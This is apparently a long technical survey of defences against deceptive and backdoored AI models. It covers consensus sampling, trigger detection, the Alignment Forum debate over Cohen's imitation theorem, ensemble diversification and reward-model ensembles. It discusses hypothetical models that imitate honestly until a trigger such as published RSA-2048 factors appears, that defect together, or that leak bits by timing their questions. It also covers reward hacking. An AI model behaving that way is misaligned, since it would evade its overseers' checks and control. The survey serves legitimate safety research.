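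The method protects better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models to get past it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, often work on many models at once. If one works on more than k − s models, the assumption that s models are safe on that prompt is false.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often and copes badly when unsafe models collude. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. If all R rounds fail, the algorithm takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one with the largest total probability under the k − s models that assign it the highest probabilities, and those models could be the unsafe ones. The risk is at most R times the average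 risk of the safe models, plus the probability of reaching this last stage multiplied by the probability that it returns something unsafe.

The paper treats the additional term as negligible for large R. This is true only if the models overlap enough. If each round has a 10% chance of success, all 50 rounds fail 0.5% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, as it might be for long texts, all 50 rounds almost always fail, and the additional term is close to the whole risk of the last stage.

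The paper's experiments simulated groups of safe and unsafe models and reported a "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model. The average was 77% for the new method and 13% for consensus sampling. However, this measure counts an abstention as a failure. The remaining share of runs, which ended with an answer from an unsafe model, can be worked out from the reported averages:

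| Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 12.6% | 75.8% | 11.7% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 77.4% | 0% | 22.6% |

The new method gave many more useful answers than consensus sampling, but also about twice as many answers from unsafe models. Almost half of consensus sampling's answers came from unsafe models, so it did not perform well in these tests either. If a system can refer a question to a human, an abstention takes some of that person's time, and the last column matters most.

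### Recognising a trigger without an honest model

All of these methods compare a suspect model with others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what a defender can do with only one model. The limits that Goldwasser and colleagues proved apply to a defender who has to find a backdoor in advance. In the 2024 paper's setting, the defender sees each input as it arrives and has to decide whether it triggers the backdoor.

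An attacker and a defender play a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses an altered function f*, also from the class, that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which pair it received. The defender can examine the function's complete description.

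The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose that each function in the class gives 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others, and that the attacker could pick f after seeing the trigger. The attacker could make f give 1 for the trigger and f* give 1 for another random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that gives 1 for one random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

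With unlimited computing time, the defender can almost always win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender, who starts without an honest model, uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs, trains a new predictor on that sample, and checks whether the two agree about the input in question. If d is 10, ε is one in a million and each sample has 200,000 inputs, then at most 20% of samples include an input on which f and f* differ, so at least 80% of the new predictors learn only from honest labels. Each of these is wrong about a random input at most 0.005% of the time. Because the trigger is also random, a majority vote over many samples will almost always give the honest answer even there.

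The exact form of this method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn. For general logic circuits of moderate size, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast defence exists, because the attacker can scramble a circuit so that no fast algorithm can detect the exception.

Decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, have a much quicker defence. Suppose that a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the probability that it reaches depth 20 or more is at most about 0.1%. Suppose also that the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the altered one, the change affects at least a fraction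 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs, so a + b must be at least 40 and at least one of the two depths must be 20 or more. The depth in the original tree is very rarely that large, because the trigger is a random input to that tree, so the depth in the altered tree almost always is. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 20, without learning anything or running the tree on other inputs.

Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, but they note that a deceptive model's trigger, unlike the one in the game, need not be random. It would arise from the training data and the design of the network, so a defender who trained new models in a similar way might get the same deceptive behaviour, and the majority vote would repeat the error. They have more hope for defences like the one for trees, which examine how a model computes its answer. Such a defence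 might detect the part of a model that infers it is no longer in training, if that part is active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs, but they have few examples that work. Developers would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. For example, the secret key that the attacker used to build the scrambled circuit would be enough to expose its trigger.

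## The dispute over the number of questions and over real training

Michael Cohen's announcement of the imitation theorem, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, started a long argument on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss each other's work. Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning, discussed with Cohen how many questions the theorem's imitation learner must ask. Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, doubted that the theorem described how anyone trains neural networks.

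### How many questions the learner must ask

In Christiano's example, the learner faces 1,000 decisions and has to ask every time. The example works for any number N of decisions and hypotheses. The correct hypothesis has a prior weight of w = 1/N, so the number of questions grows like 1/w. Cohen agreed, and added that the bound in the paper was worse. Christiano thought that w for a model of a human was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which makes asking 1/w questions hopeless. The errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only with log(1/w).

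Kosoy replied with an algorithm that uses one more piece of information, a limit on the total weight of *malign* hypotheses, those that would steer the system towards catastrophe. In the simplest version there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Let δ be the least prior weight that the true hypothesis could have, and let ε be the most that all the malign hypotheses could have together. The learner discards every hypothesis that starts below δ. It then does the following in each round:

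1. It adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, giving p₀, and of those that predict 1, giving p₁.
2. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, it takes the action with the larger total.
3. Otherwise it asks the human and deletes every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

Suppose p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε. The malign hypotheses cannot have changed the result, because even if they all predict 0, removing them lowers p₀ by at most ε, and the remaining hypotheses still favour 0. Kosoy assumes that the choice of the other hypotheses is safe, and that asking the human never makes a safe situation dangerous. She acknowledges that both assumptions need scrutiny. For example, a series of actions could be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless hypothesis.

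To bound the number of questions, let m be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner asks only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so either answer leaves a weight of at most (m + ε)/2. Each question therefore at least halves m − ε. Since m starts at no more than 1, about log₂(1/ε) questions bring it down to 2ε. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left, and every further question deletes at least one. Up to constant factors, Kosoy gives the total as log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

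If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, ε/δ is 1,000. The formula gives about 10 questions for the halving and about 1,000 for the rest (2,000 with the constant factor). Plain enumeration might need almost a million questions, because the class could contain a million hypotheses of weight δ.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for a Bayesian learner and a human who behaves predictably. If the human's behaviour is partly random, a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making a plainly different prediction, and Christiano expected the number of questions to grow like (ε/δ)². If ε/δ were 1,000, the learner would need about a million questions.

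The ratio could be far larger. Priors of this kind usually halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the true model is 100 bits longer than its malign rivals, ε/δ is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A human answering a billion questions a second would need about 40 trillion years to answer that many. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio at least this large. In a model a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he saw no reason to expect honest and deceptive models to match in length that closely.

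Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to remove a single malign hypothesis, however much weight it has, because the question is asked when the hypothesis is about to depart from the true model. Christiano replied that if a malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true model, adding bits to it can produce about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are no longer than the true model. If the added bits were meaningless padding, the variants would all depart at the same time, and one answer would rule them all out. But the added bits could also specify when to depart, and 100 bits are more than enough to give each variant a different time.

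The number of questions also depends on how closely the learner's risk has to match the demonstrator's. Christiano expected that keeping the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + η of the demonstrator's would take at least about 1/η questions, or a million if η is one in a million. Cohen doubted that fewer would be enough. Cohen had not proved that the algorithm could achieve such a factor at all, but was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique.

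### Whether deceptive hypotheses are simpler than honest ones

Cohen expected the ratio to be manageable because most hypotheses that begin with more weight than the true one are bad predictors. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph of text, at least half of them will have predicted something else, and the next observations will reduce their number in the same way. The phase that requires many questions begins only when the heaviest remaining hypotheses can all predict correctly and some deceptively do not. By then the figure of 2^(−10¹⁴) no longer matters, and the number of questions depends on how the weight of the deceptive hypotheses compares with that of the true one. Christiano agreed that the early phase would be fast, but wanted this step formalised, because a theorem that relies on it establishes little without it.

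Cohen's main argument about the comparison was that a deceptive model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it. The part that computes the right answer is itself a model, and it should be shorter than the whole. If all deceptive hypotheses were honest ones with instructions added, the problem would almost disappear. Under the usual priors, all the extensions of a program together have no more weight than the program itself, so ε/δ would be small.

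Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that contains it. A program that computes a million digits of π and then uses them is much shorter than a list of those digits, even though it produces the list as it runs. A deceptive model might likewise be a short program that reasons its way to a detailed model of the human. Cohen's argument then requires an honest program that does the same reasoning and reports its conclusion. Nobody has shown that the instructions for finding and reporting that conclusion are short. Christiano noted that if they always were, designers could just use the simplest model that fits the data. Cohen said that this was the most likely case, and that the work on consensus was for the possibility that it was wrong.

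Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argued that nobody could yet show that deceptive models are more complex than honest ones. If the task involves predicting people, even an honest model has to describe planning and goals, so a deceptive model may be able to use the same machinery without added complexity. Favouring fast programs might not help either, since a deceptive model could spread the computation it needs to depart from honest behaviour over months of normal operation. Cohen answered that some approaches might work, although nobody could be sure of them.

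Hubinger gave a reason to expect honest models to be longer. Consider two agents that both search for the action with the highest expected value, one according to the intended objective U₁ and the other according to some other objective U₂. If K is the length of the shortest description, then

K(honest agent) − K(deceptive agent) ≈ K(U₁) − K(U₂)

A deceptive agent performs well in training with almost any U₂, so U₂ can be very simple, whereas U₁ has to encode everything the designers want. This is a serious argument about training an agent to pursue a goal, but it applies less directly to Cohen's imitator, whose honest hypothesis models a person and need not contain a formula for what people want.

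Christiano thought that Cohen's view was clearly wrong for a learner that considers every possible program. A short program can describe a universe with simple physics in which intelligent beings evolve, and these beings could be the simulators of Christiano's earlier example. The true hypothesis has to describe our physics and also the *bridge rules*, which specify where in the universe the learner's observations occur. The simulators would aim at moments when a learner's decisions matter, and this picks out the place using few bits.

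Kosoy at first answered that such a saving would be evidence that we live in a simulation, but later withdrew this. She then proposed a prior that allows a large budget for bridge rules, so that a short way of finding the learner would no longer be an advantage. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw, such as a poor choice of programming language for measuring length. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because a bias in the prior would favour attackers from universes that fit the bias, and those attackers would tend to target learners in universes like their own.

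None of this determines the ratio for neural networks. In the discussion of Demski's post, Hubinger argued that even if honest programs were always shorter, the biases of neural network training might still favour deceptive models, and Cohen agreed.

### Whether deceptive hypotheses would depart together

The ratio ε/δ gives only an upper limit on the number of questions, up to constant factors. The learner comes close to that limit if the deceptive hypotheses depart one at a time, but Cohen doubted that they would. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many hypotheses would choose the same ones, and a single answer would then delete them all. Departing separately could exhaust the humans' willingness to answer, but only the hypotheses that had waited would benefit. Cohen compared the first to depart to front-line soldiers who face certain death so that those behind them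 can win, and saw no reason for any hypothesis to volunteer.

Christiano thought that competent hypotheses would avoid crowded moments. In his example, humans will answer a billion questions and there are 2 billion deceptive hypotheses. Among the 2 billion best opportunities to depart, at least one must have no more than a 50% chance of a question. A hypothesis could depart then, so people should expect to lose at least half of what they could lose at the 2-billionth best opportunity. Cohen replied that the hypotheses make their predictions first, and any departure by one that the learner has kept triggers a question, so the learner doesn't divide a fixed number of questions among moments.

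Cohen is right about the algorithm as defined, which sets no limit on the number of questions. Christiano's argument applies once the operators refuse to answer more than a certain number, and real operators would have some limit. Cohen preferred to measure the long-run share of steps that need a question, and by that measure the method could still count as a success if an attempt at deception was delayed long enough.

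Hubinger asked why deceptive hypotheses wouldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they never interact, that each has only one chance to act, and that a hypothesis that refuses to cooperate gains as much from the others' cooperation as one that takes part. Hubinger pointed out that a class rich enough to contain uncooperative hypotheses also contains cooperative ones, which could imitate the true model until it had dropped out of the learner's set and then all stop imitating it at once. Another participant suggested that deceptive hypotheses might have partly compatible goals, so that one would rather another succeeded than have the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought this would be rare, because a world arranged by a random deceptive model would probably be almost worthless to any other.

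An example by Koen Holtman, another participant in the thread, shows that deceptive models can all depart from the demonstrator's behavior at the same time without coordinating. There are 10¹⁰ models of the demonstrator with equal prior weights. One is correct, and each of the others has a different goal but imitates the demonstrator perfectly to avoid being destroyed. At some point the demonstrator is distracted, and a single action would kill them. Every deceptive model chooses that action because the demonstrator's death would free it to pursue its own goal.

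The outcome depends on the threshold α, the fraction in Cohen's rule for keeping a model. With equal weights, the rule keeps 1/α models. If α is 10⁻⁴, it keeps 10,000 out of 10 billion, so the true model has a one in a million chance of being among them. The 10,000 will almost certainly all agree, and the learner kills the demonstrator without asking. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, the learner keeps all the models, the true one disagrees, and the learner asks. Hubinger's scenario fails for the same reason when α is low enough, as Cohen pointed out. But a lower α also keeps more deceptive models, each of which can force a question.

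Holtman also said that after the killing, the learner eventually asks again, gets no response, and discards every model that predicted one. This leaves only the hypothesis that the demonstrator always intended to die and do nothing. The theorem compares the learner with a fixed demonstrator policy, but here the learner's own action has determined which policy the data support.

### Who controls when the learner asks

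In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski lists five objections to consensus methods and treats one as decisive: a deceptive hypothesis can choose when the learner asks a question. For example, a self-driving car might hand control to a human in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

Cohen answered that an imitator copies what the human would do when called. If a human called at the last moment would crash, the honest models predict the crash, and the car crashes whether or not it calls the human. Demski replied that the human would then have to act as a driver forever, because one who had stopped paying attention might be mid-drink when called. Cohen suggested warning the human a few steps ahead, so that a small team in driving simulators could serve many cars.

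The larger worry is that asking a question itself sends a signal to the outside world. Cohen estimated that a deceptive hypothesis could send about 20 bits this way. It can force only one question, because the answer then eliminates it, and choosing one step out of about a million to ask it conveys enough information to specify a number such as 469,712. Several hypotheses could send a longer message together, but any hypothesis outside the plan could spoil it by forcing another question. Cohen thought that even a billion well-timed questions could not cause human extinction, and offered to add random questions as well. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit the channel. Cohen considered this assumption reasonable for choosing what to research but not for estimating probability, because it treats a 20-bit channel and an unlimited one alike.

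Operators cannot avoid the problem by keeping the learner somewhere safe until it has finished asking questions. Demski notes that for a class containing all programs up to some length, the best general upper bound on the time to convergence grows faster than any computable function of that length. The learner might therefore need an answer at any point in the future. Cohen thought keeping a human available would be a small burden.

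### One trained network instead of many hypotheses

Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves be deceptive. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the research, but then objected that gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, does not keep track of competing models. It repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers to reduce error and ends with the single model that was easiest to find. Having a correct model somewhere in the hypothesis class therefore provides little reassurance.

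Kosoy saw no sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, since any effective learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian reasoning in some sense. Developers could train several networks from different random starting points, add noise to the training, or evolve a population of networks, and then check how well the networks agree. They could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see whether it was much harder to train or needed larger weights. If it was about as easy, the data would not be enough to decide between the two predictions. Kosoy called the general method *confidence thresholds* and acknowledged that these versions would have no formal guarantees.

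Hubinger replied that networks produced by the same basic training process tend to be highly correlated, and that larger networks seem to vary less from run to run. Demski made the same objection, and calculated how many runs would be needed if they were independent. If each run had a 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would give about a 65% chance of at least one, and 29 runs would give 95%. If the chance were 0.01% per run, reaching 95% would take about 30,000 runs, and the system would have to run all of those models for every decision. But Demski thought the chances were almost entirely correlated, so if a training method produces deceptive models, repeating it may just produce more of them.

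Cohen replied that finding one good model already means considering many, so the learner could keep the next-best ones. Demski answered that gradient descent passes through a series of closely related versions of one network. The earlier versions are worse, and they may already contain the beginnings of any flaws in the last one. Cohen thought that any process capable of producing general intelligence would have to generate varied hypotheses, perhaps inside a single large network. Hubinger agreed that a trained agent might do so, but said the process that produced it need not, just as evolution produced human scientists without doing science itself.

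But if the varied hypotheses exist only inside the trained agent, the agent itself decides when to ask, and Cohen's theorem no longer guarantees safety.

Kosoy suggested training a network to make that decision well, using artificial environments in which the trainers know the correct probabilities. If pᵢ is the network's probability for outcome i and qᵢ is the true probability, its reward for a prediction would be

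1 − (1 − a) · maxᵢ (pᵢ + b)/(qᵢ + b)

where a and b are small positive numbers. The reward for asking is zero. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. Giving a probability of 20% to an outcome whose true probability is 1% costs about 8.5. The network therefore does best if it predicts only when it is very sure.

Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could earn this reward in training and stop cooperating later. It might wait for someone to publish the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor, since trainers could not fake that event. Kosoy answered that the network would have no contact with the real world during this training. If the real world resembled a draw from the same collection of environments, the network could not tell when training had ended. Hubinger thought no competitive system could learn this way, because useful systems need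 real data, and internet text alone reveals a great deal about the date and the state of the world. Developers have since trained large language models on enormous amounts of such text, which favours Hubinger's premise.

Demski also considers the case without realizability, where no model is exactly right. He imagines a learner that imitates Sally and keeps its 100 best models. An honest model happens to predict her opinions about flowers, and a deceptive one predicts her opinions about butter. If butter then becomes important in her life, the honest model loses weight and may drop out, leaving 100 deceptive models that can all depart from her behavior at once. Cohen replied that this kind of bad luck should affect honest and deceptive models equally, since there should be models of both kinds that capture each fact about her. Demski found this a new way to look at the problem but was not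 convinced. Without realizability, the ranking of the models can change forever, and no fixed number of top models is sure to include an honest one.

A commenter, SoerenMind, proposed a compromise in the discussion of Demski's post. Approximate Bayesian methods can sample many hypotheses from a single training run and look for inputs on which those hypotheses disagree. This takes less computation than repeated training. As with any consensus rule, at least one of the sampled hypotheses has to be safe on each input, so the method still depends on the samples differing in a way that ensures this. SoerenMind agreed with Demski that it is dangerous to let deceptive hypotheses choose when to ask questions.

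Cohen claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning, and accepted that neural networks might share errors. Cohen told Demski that the result reduced the problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, and suggested starting with the 2016 agenda's section on inductive ambiguity identification. Demski knew people who had thought hard about consensus methods and given up on them as fruitless. Cohen replied that even ten hours of failed attempts to adapt the method to neural networks would not be enough reason to abandon the only theoretical solution available.

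Hubinger returned to the wider problem in 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. By then, developers had seen misaligned behaviour emerge in production models and in the environments used to train them. Hubinger considered these cases the easy version of the problem, and did not think developers had yet encountered the difficulties that gave reason to expect it to be hard.

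## Experiments on whether neural networks notice ambiguous training data

Cohen's proposal left open how to get varied hypotheses out of a neural network. Machine-learning researchers have worked on this because classifiers often fail when conditions change. In their experiments, the training data usually fit two concepts. The researchers know both, and neither is deceptive, which makes the experiments an easier test than a deceptive hypothesis would be.

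### Training predictors to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start from a data set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can fit it by recognising either the animal or the background, and only a picture such as a cow in the desert distinguishes the two concepts. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads, each serving as a separate hypothesis. The heads must all label the training pictures correctly while making statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set of pictures that includes the unfamiliar combinations.

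To make two heads independent, training minimises the mutual information between their predictions a and b:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information between two heads is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. If each head predicts "cow" half the time, this happens when they disagree on half of the pictures. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a second head that reversed every prediction of the first would always disagree with it but still rely on the same feature. Its mutual information with the first head would be as high as that of an exact copy.

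In the second stage, the system ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, asks a human to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. The 2016 agenda called for questions of this kind, but the system asks them all at once and then discards the other heads. With only one head left, it has no other predictions to compare, so it cannot detect an ambiguity that first appears in use.

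The main test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture that showed a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. When they gave the ordinary ensemble the same chance to ask for labels and choose between its members, it reached only 36.0%, because both members had learned much the same thing.

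Once the heads differed, choosing between them took few labels. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two conventional retraining methods did with 128. In another test, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training. One label was enough to identify the better head. Lee and colleagues could also tell the heads apart without new labels by mapping which part of a training image each one relied on. Both heads gave the same answer, but one used the digit and the other used the photograph. To choose the better head from these maps, someone still had to know that the photograph was the part that mattered.

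However, DivDis did worse than an older method on a data set of faces in which some training pictures already went against the misleading correlation. It scored 55% on the worst group, compared with 81% for the older method, which was tuned using extra labels.

### How much the unlabelled data decide

*Agree to Disagree* introduced a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. D-BAT trains models to agree on the training data and to disagree as much as possible on data from outside the training distribution. Both methods depend on the share of unlabelled inputs on which the concepts disagree, which *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls the *mix rate*. DivDis works best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. In tests on six data sets with mix rates from 0.1 to 1, each method performed worse as the rate moved away from the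 best value for that method.

The paper's own method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on the mix rate. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled inputs, two heads and a lower limit of 0.1. ACE finds the 50 inputs most likely to get a "no" from the first head and a "yes" from the second, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same with the 50 inputs most likely to get the opposite answers, and lets the heads agree on the rest. With a limit of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was also 0.1, although its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a limit of 0.5, it was the best method at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

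Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a benchmark where the task is to tell whether an event really happened or something tampered with the measurements of it. The task is a simple relative of the story about the diamond and the camera. ACE was competitive with existing methods even though it did not use the untrustworthy measurements. This is encouraging for cases where the evidence is misleading and the classifier has no goal.

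A rare trigger is a much harder case. If a hypothesis differs from the intended answer on one input in a million, the lower limit on the mix rate has to be below one in a million. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, ACE would round the required number of disagreements down to zero. If the designers set a higher limit, the heads would have to disagree about something else, such as the background.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT also depends heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining, the general training it receives before the task. Using the second-best option instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. According to the paper, training more hypotheses does not make up for a poor choice in practice.

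Later researchers have tried to reduce what these methods require. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled inputs. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) add small adjustable layers to a single trained network and search the layers' settings for variants that match the original's accuracy but make different predictions. They found such variants on three image datasets without retraining the network. This partly answers Hubinger's objection that gradient descent produces only one model, but it does not show that any variant is right where the original is wrong, which a consensus rule requires.

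*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners that receive data from several environments and look for a feature whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. If the misleading correlation does not vary detectably between the environments, it can be impossible for any algorithm to identify the intended feature, even with unlimited data. A learner can therefore learn more from a few dissimilar environments than from many similar ones.

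### An agent that asks for help

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent crosses a level, avoids monsters and collects a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed an earlier finding that agents trained this way learn to go right. When the coin is in the middle of a level, they run to the end and usually ignore it. More varied training prevents this problem. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

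Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, left the training unchanged and tested whether the agent could instead ask for help. They trained one agent on the standard levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the next move whenever a measure of the first agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold. The first agent had a single policy and, unlike a KWIK learner, did not compare hypotheses. Five of the uncertainty measures tested were based on how evenly the policy spread probability over the possible moves.

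With each of the five measures, the agent collected the coin more often when it could ask for help than when it acted alone, even if it asked very rarely. But it rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, where the coin had always been during training, and by then it had already passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues next tried a standard anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those in training. When the detector received the raw image, it did barely better than the five measures. It did clearly better with the agent's internal representation of the scene, taken from the next-to-last layer of the network, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin. An agent that asked for help at random moments clearly beat the five measures and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Trinh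 and colleagues suspect that random asking did well because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert could step in before the agent had made a mistake.

To find out how much better the timing of calls to the expert could be, the researchers trained two further systems to decide when to call. Both were trained on the new levels, which gave them an unfair advantage. One received the raw image, and the other received only the first agent's internal representation.

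| Input to the system that decides when to ask | Requests with the coin on screen | Requests with no coin on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of moves | 0% of moves |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of moves | 13.4% of moves |

Both systems did far better than any of the earlier methods. The system with the raw image called the expert when the coin appeared. The other called the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were, and did not appear to respond to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since an earlier layer might contain information that the next-to-last one has lost. But the conclusion would explain the bad timing, because an agent that does not distinguish a coin from the scenery cannot be uncertain about the difference. In training, the agent could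 earn every reward without making that distinction. It was in the same position as the tank classifier that could not tell a plywood decoy from a tank.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from a larger study. It compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the strongest. Danesh and colleagues also trained policies to make this decision directly in the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, these did better with access to the raw observations than with only the agent's internal features or its probabilities for each move. An agent that has only practised working alone does not seem to acquire a usable signal of when it needs help. All the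 experts were programs, so the study provides little evidence about how human experts would cope.

Pretraining may supply the missing representation. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested models on ambiguous tasks, such as a training set of red squares and blue circles, which doesn't determine how to label a blue square. Models with general pretraining needed up to five times fewer labels when they requested labels for the examples they were least sure about. Models without pretraining gained nothing from choosing examples this way, or did worse. The pretrained models picked out examples with unusual backgrounds or rare categories, and their internal representations separated these features much more clearly than those of the other models. So an agent built on a large pretrained model would probably register the coin,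 but it might still not treat the coin as a reason to ask.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes an agent that uses an early form of ACE and keeps learning in levels where the coin has been moved, without any information about reward there. The agent learned to collect the coin. Like DivDis, the method needed access to situations in which the two goals call for different behavior.

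### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses by how much people would like them. The language model may then learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different errors, because a response that one scores too highly will get a low score from the others.

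Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five networks from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the sample of text it is trained on. They then fine-tuned each network five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

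The reward models differed much more when picking the best of many new summaries. Given 16 candidates, two models from the same pretraining run chose the same one 57% of the time, and two from different runs did so 40% of the time. Random choice would give about 6%. Training a language model to score highly with one of the reward models increased the disagreement further. Ambiguity identification is meant to detect this kind of disagreement, which appeared even though the models had looked equally good in testing.

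Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, combining the five scores by taking either their average or the lowest. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model.

| Reward model used to choose | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | – |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% | 86.8% |
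| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining removed about a third of the single model's losses, and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning removed about a seventh. Of the ways to combine the members' scores, taking the lowest is closest to a consensus rule, since a response scores well only if every member rates it highly. It did slightly worse than taking the average.

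Some errors persisted in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that language models developed in training because all the members of the ensemble rewarded them. Taking the lowest of the members' five scores doesn't prevent this when all five are too high. A model trained to be helpful came to answer in lists about half the time, though only about 8% of responses in the human preference data had that format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected responses. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. In a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

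A consensus rule would miss these errors because the ensemble members share them, and the training procedure found them without being designed to. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but not far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimisation pushes the language model towards such regions. The evaluation was also affected, because the larger reward model used to score the results had been trained on the same preference data. A separate language model that had not been trained on those data detected more reward hacking.

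The members had the same architecture, the same source of text and the same human preferences, so the experiment probably understates what more varied models could achieve. Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less computation, rather than more varied ones. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that put several heads on one shared network or add small trainable modules to it. These designs save computation by sharing the pretrained part, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that variety in that part helped most.

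### Errors shared by models from different companies

Language models can make the same mistakes even though competing companies use different data, designs and training. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%, respectively.

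Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, shared a basic architecture or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement on errors, and a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about five. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

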